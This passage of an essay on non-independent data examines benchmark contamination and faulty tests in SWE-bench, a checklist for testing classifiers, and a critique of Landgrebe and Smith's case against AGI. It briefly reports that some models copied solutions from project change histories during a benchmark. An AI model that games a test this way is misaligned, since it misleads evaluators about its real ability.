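Keeping training and test data apart is even harder for language models, because developers train them on much of the public web, where many benchmarks and their answers are published. This form of leakage is called contamination. If the developer doesn't disclose the training data, outsiders can rarely tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced a solution from that data.

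The widely used programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows how contamination can combine with errors in the test. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the unrepaired code, and has to write a repair that passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after software engineers had screened the problems. The company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two separate reasons for stopping.

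One reason is faulty tests. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct repair didn't need. One problem required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.
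- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI picked, which were hard for o3, and not the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest score a model could earn without it would be about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room left for real progress.

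The other reason is memorization. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. Each model reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number. This shows that the models had been trained on some of the problems, but OpenAI doesn't report how many, or how many points memorization added to their scores.

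Faulty tests and memorization can cancel out or reinforce each other. A test that rejects correct repairs lowers the score of a model that works from the description alone, but a model that has memorized the original repair can still pass. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` option that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included memorized information about roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

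Tests can also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for half of the 500 problems, and scores fell by 14.6 points on average. All of the top 30 programs changed rank, and the leader dropped to fifth place.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and reports that the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, the company found that roughly 30% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty too and withdrew the recommendation. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. These models got the answers during the test, so cleaning the training data would not have helped.

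Even with new tests and clean training data, the problems would not be independent. In the original SWE-bench, from which OpenAI selected the 500, 850 of the 2,294 problems come from a single project, the web framework Django (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). A model that happens to be good at Django gets a large advantage, and 12 projects are too few clusters to estimate reliably how well it would do on others.

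### A procedure for testing

*REFORMS*, a checklist by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), in *REFORMS*, has 32 items for researchers who use machine learning. It starts by asking which population the claim is about, and the rest of a test follows from the answer. For the shop, which wants to classify reviews by new customers, the steps would be:

1. **Identify the independent unit.** Here it is the writer, or the site if the shop plans to use the classifier on other sites.
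2. **Split by that unit.** The shop holds out all the reviews by 40 of its 200 writers, and moves near-copies by different writers to the same side. It chooses words and settings using only the other 160 writers. If the classifier will run for a year without retraining, the test reviews should also be the latest ones.
3. **Report results for each source.** The website and the app get separate error rates, and so do small groups such as the professional cooks, if there are enough of them.
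4. **Cluster the errors.** Suppose the classifier errs on 10% of the 2,000 test reviews. The ordinary standard error is 0.7 points. If the correlation within a writer is 0.1, the clustered one is 1.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 13%.
5. **Test on a new source.** The shop labels reviews from a site that played no part in training, and uses them only once, at the end. If it tries ten classifiers on them and keeps the best, it has selected on its test data.

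For the last step, the shop should collect one review each from many people. At an error rate of 10%, 400 reviews by 400 independent writers give a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, slightly lower than the 2,000 reviews by 40 writers gave, with a fifth of the labelling. That standard error covers only the one new site. Accuracy can differ widely between new sites, as it did in the study of unreliable news, so a second new site would be more useful than another thousand reviews from the first.

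## Does non-i.i.d. data put human-level ability out of reach?

Most of the failures described so far have at least a partial remedy, such as more writers, more sources or a better test. Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith have argued since 2019 that human behaviour violates the i.i.d. assumption so thoroughly that there is no remedy, and that no machine will therefore ever achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do whatever human intelligence can do.

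### The argument in steps

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, built their case on conversation. They treat the ability to talk with people about anything as a necessary condition for AGI, and argue that no mathematical model can capture it. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, put more weight on ergodicity, a property that links one history of a process to its long-run averages. Together, the papers give this argument:

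1. A computer can reproduce a behaviour only if a mathematical model can capture it.
2. A model learned from examples is reliable only if its training data and the data it meets in use come from the same fixed distribution.
3. People and their surroundings are complex systems, whose behaviour is non-ergodic. One history of such a system does not reveal its long-run averages.
4. No sample of human behaviour is therefore adequate, however large it is.
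5. Equations written by hand can't replace the sample, because too many variables interact.
6. General intelligence requires this kind of behaviour, so no machine can have it.

Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, claim that nobody can obtain the necessary models. Their argument doesn't depend on the speed of computers or on the mind being immaterial.

### What ergodicity means

A process is ergodic if the average along one long run approaches the average over all possible runs. For a quantity f measured at the steps X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ, this means that as n grows

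(f(X₁) + f(X₂) + … + f(Xₙ)) / n → E[f]

where E[f] is the expected value. An ergodic process has no separate regions in which a run can get stuck. The feed that switches between two topics is ergodic, because any long stretch of it shows how common each topic is. A coin flipped once and written down n times is not. Its average over all runs is ½, but every single run consists entirely of heads or entirely of tails.

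Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the idea with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor over all players is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, a gain of 5% per round. But a player who wins as often as they lose multiplies their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5% per round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

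After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have about $13,150 on average, but the median player has 52 cents. Only about 14% of players are ahead, and a few enormous fortunes account for the high average.

The gamble is still easy to learn because, although wealth is non-ergodic, the factors that multiply it are i.i.d. Someone who watched one player for 1,000 rounds could estimate the 5% gain and the 5% loss to within about 3 percentage points. Landgrebe and Smith say the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack such recurring patterns. In that case, the gamble illustrates the definition, but the claim that human behaviour contains no learnable patterns needs separate evidence.

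A process can be non-ergodic without any distribution shift, as the repeated coin flip is. One run reveals little about the others, but a thousand runs show that about half are heads. Training text is like many runs because it comes from millions of writers. But more writers can't provide next year's text, because history as a whole happens only once. The argument therefore depends on how much human behaviour changes over time, and on whether anything learnable stays the same.

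### A missing guarantee does not imply failure

As Landgrebe and Smith say, a small training error guarantees nothing about how well a model will work on data from another distribution. But a model can still work without a guarantee. The shop's 100-word classifier lost its guarantee once we counted 200 writers instead of 10,000 reviews, but its predictions stayed the same.

In *Making AI Meaningful Again*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) wrote that a model will fail on data that don't match its training distribution. One of their examples is a German sentence about ordering a man called Mehl to run. In January 2019, Google Translate translated it as "We have ordered flour to run", because "Mehl" is also the German word for flour.

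Models do make such mistakes, but the experiments in earlier sections show that the drop in performance varies. On pages from outside the tobacco archive, document classifiers that used only the image lost far more accuracy than those that used the text. Language models got gradually worse as they were tested on text from further outside their training period.

Some regularities hold under any change of distribution. A program that has learned the rule for comparing two numbers makes no errors on any pair, so its expected error is zero under every distribution of pairs. A program that has only memorized the answers for particular pairs may fail on others. How well a model copes with a change of distribution therefore depends on whether it has learned the rule or memorized answers, which the statistics of the data alone don't determine.

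A model also needs to stay accurate only until its next update. Landgrebe and Smith point out that spam filters need frequent retraining because senders change their methods. Retraining is a burden, but it is how developers cope with a changing distribution.

Guarantees are also possible for dependent data. The token-level bounds for language models don't require independence or a fixed distribution, although they cover only new tokens in contexts from the training data.

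Landgrebe and Smith also predict that models will be unable to cope with token sequences that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 sequences of 20 tokens, and a training set of 10 trillion tokens contains at most 10^13 of them. Most questions longer than a few sentences are therefore new to the model, yet it can answer many of them. If they mean sequences that share no useful pattern with the training data, the prediction is more plausible, but someone still has to show that human situations produce such sequences.

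### Must a model predict what people say?

Landgrebe and Smith's 2019 argument about conversation uses the example of two people, Mary and Jack. In the seventh round, Mary says something that Jack can interpret only by recalling the third. It reminds him of an experience she knows nothing about, and his answer surprises her. They call such replies erratic and argue that standard models of random processes can't handle them, because these models assume, for example, that only the latest state matters.

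Language models don't make that assumption. They can use everything said so far, up to the length of their context. They have no access to Jack's private memory, but neither does Mary, and she can still talk to him. To take Jack's place in a conversation, a program needs to give a sensible answer, not necessarily the one Jack would have given. Similarly, a model can learn how often people name each tennis player as the greatest without being able to predict the next person's choice.

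Landgrebe and Smith have a better point about missing data. Recordings contain what people said but not how their listeners interpreted it, and that interpretation links each remark to the next. A model has to infer it from the words that follow. How well this works has to be tested, and their 2019 evidence is out of date. They cited GPT-2, which answered 4.1% of questions correctly on one test. On the specialist questions of AA-Omniscience, the best score by late 2026 was 67%. The tests differ, and answering questions is easier than open conversation, but a 2019 score is weak evidence about what is impossible.

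### Are human data as hard as the worst case?

People learn in the same changing world, so non-ergodic surroundings can't make adequate behaviour impossible in general. Landgrebe and Smith agree, and define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond well to such surroundings without preparation, an ability they attribute largely to evolution. In 2019 they allowed that something without human DNA or neurons could evolve to hold convincing conversations, if it had real intentions and could modify itself. But they deny that anyone can write or train a program to hold such conversations.

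Landgrebe and Smith also answer two common replies. The first is that a computer could simulate the physics of a brain. They respond that nobody could measure the starting state of its roughly 10^26 interacting particles. This is a strong objection to simulating a brain, but a program can match a human ability without doing that, as Go programs that beat the best players show. The second relies on theorems which prove that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith correctly object that these theorems don't show that training on finite data will find the right network.

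The argument is still incomplete without a reason to believe that human behaviour in particular can't be learned. Such a reason is hard to supply, as a failed proof from 2024 shows. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed to have proved that no practical procedure can learn human-like behaviour from examples. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, explains where the proof goes wrong.

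The data in the proof are pairs of a situation and what a person did in it. The learner has to find a program of limited length that picks a suitable behaviour at least slightly more often than chance. A method that could do this for every distribution of data would also solve a problem that theorists already consider intractable, so no practical method can. That problem is to determine whether some short program predicts every label in a distribution of examples or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, given that one of the two is true.

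But human behaviour is one particular, highly structured distribution. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. As Guerzhoy points out, we could replace "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of images, and it would also show that no program can learn to classify those images, even though neural networks have done so since 2012.

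Stone's theorem on high dimension has a similar limitation. It describes how slowly error falls with more data in the worst case, and the scaling laws show that language models learn from text much faster than that.

Some distributions are unlearnable in practice, such as the outputs of a cryptographic function designed to look random. One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including those that compute such functions. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and use pen and paper for long calculations. Learning may become easy if the data include the intermediate steps, but without them the task is no longer a natural test of human-like ability.

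A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. Networks designed for images learn from them efficiently because their structure suits images. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that no suitable method exists for human behaviour in general. Landgrebe and Smith would also have to prove this, because calling human behaviour complex and non-ergodic doesn't show that it lacks structure a learning method could use.

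### A proof that was not in the training data

Landgrebe and Smith dismiss high benchmark scores largely because of contamination, citing OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified among other evidence. They concede that flawed benchmarks don't prove AGI impossible, and that models keep improving on tests designed to resist contamination.

Contamination cannot explain a result that nobody had found before. On November 20, 2026, six weeks after the date on their paper, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof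 might come in 2050.

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the proof itself.

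Alessandro Masullo had privately shared a human-written draft of another proof months earlier, but it did not become public until hours after Alpöge's announcement. Readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Even if the draft had somehow reached Claude, it would probably not have supplied a finished proof.

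The result is less clear as evidence about what a model can do alone, because Alpöge guided Claude for months. A Quanta Magazine article that Torres summarizes contrasts this with OpenAI's release in October of hundreds of mathematical results, most of which came from a single prompt. It is also too early to say how original the proof is. Tao said in March that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, but mathematicians have not yet worked through the 17 million lines to see whether the proof contains either.

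Landgrebe and Smith distinguish complex systems from "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. They could reply that mathematics is a logic system, since its rules don't drift and a valid proof stays valid. They also accept in their 2019 paper that machines can outperform people where a program can score the results automatically, as in Go. Lean provides that kind of check for proofs.

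This answer protects the argument but narrows its scope. The rules for checking a proof are fixed, but people have no known recipe for finding one, and they usually count finding proofs among the highest achievements of intelligence. If finding proofs can fall on the "logic" side, the line between the two kinds of system no longer separates routine work from creative work. A more informative test is how machines perform where the surroundings change and nobody can write down the rules.

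### Driving among people

Driving is one such setting. In 2019, Landgrebe and Smith expected that machines would soon be able to drive on a highway in roughly average weather, because such driving is repetitive. City driving is less repetitive because pedestrians and other drivers behave in countless ways.

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In its published comparisons, its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. These are the company's own figures, but the difference is large and was measured in real traffic rather than on a fixed benchmark. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) also describes self-driving cars as safer than humans.

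A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 fits Landgrebe and Smith's account better. Traffic lights went dark in parts of the city, and some of Waymo's cars stopped in the road and held up traffic. The company temporarily suspended its service there.

Both facts can be true because an injury rate is an average. A situation that comes up once in a million miles hardly affects it, even if the car handles that situation badly every time. The record shows that a machine can act more safely in an open environment than people do on average, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no adequate sample of such an environment exists. But a car with a good average may still not deal with unusual events as a person would, as the power cut showed.

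Much of a driver's skill is practical intelligence, which operates below conscious thought, and instrumented cars can record the situations in which people use it. Driving is therefore also relevant to the claim in the 2026 paper that no training data for practical intelligence could ever exist.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests whether leading models can reliably answer easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. It has 544 new questions, in 136 groups of four closely related versions. It includes only questions that at least one model used for screening got wrong.

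The five most reliable of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under a stricter measure, a model gets four tries at each of the four versions in a group, and the group counts as solved only if all 16 answers are correct. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, 0.97^16 = 61% of the groups would pass. The actual figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong in all six tries, and the rest from questions it got right only some of the time.

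The best models got nearly all of these new questions right, so the results don't support the prediction that models can't cope with new sequences. Most of the errors also don't seem to come from a missing ability. Among the 12 most reliable models, between 61% and 85% of the groups with any error had errors on just one of the four versions.

Some errors fit the idea that models fall back on familiar data. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the changed detail. Visual mistakes accounted for 73%, and more reasoning did little to prevent them. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its score on the strict measure fell from 97.5% to 55.1% for mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% for vision.

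People also make mistakes on these questions. Individuals got 90.8% of the original versions right, even after Kelly and colleagues had dropped every question that fewer than three of four people solved. Nobody measured how consistently one person answers all four versions, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, but they easily counted objects, which was hard for models.

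### Tasks without a clear right answer

The exam's questions all have answers that a grader can check. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first test of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Williams similarly raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and coding.

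This is the best current evidence for Landgrebe and Smith's side, but a shortage of good feedback explains it more simply than non-ergodicity does. Developers can train a model by trial and error on millions of problems if a program can score each attempt. No program can reliably score a research paper or a conversation, a difficulty that Landgrebe and Smith described in 2019. The shortage slows learning, but nobody has shown that it sets a permanent limit.

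Kapoor and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the gap will close. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat their tests regularly with better models. The impossibility claim will look more plausible if reviewers still reject the agents' papers after years of progress on every task that can be scored. If reviewers start to accept the papers, Landgrebe and Smith will have to count open-ended research as a logic system too, or give up the claim.
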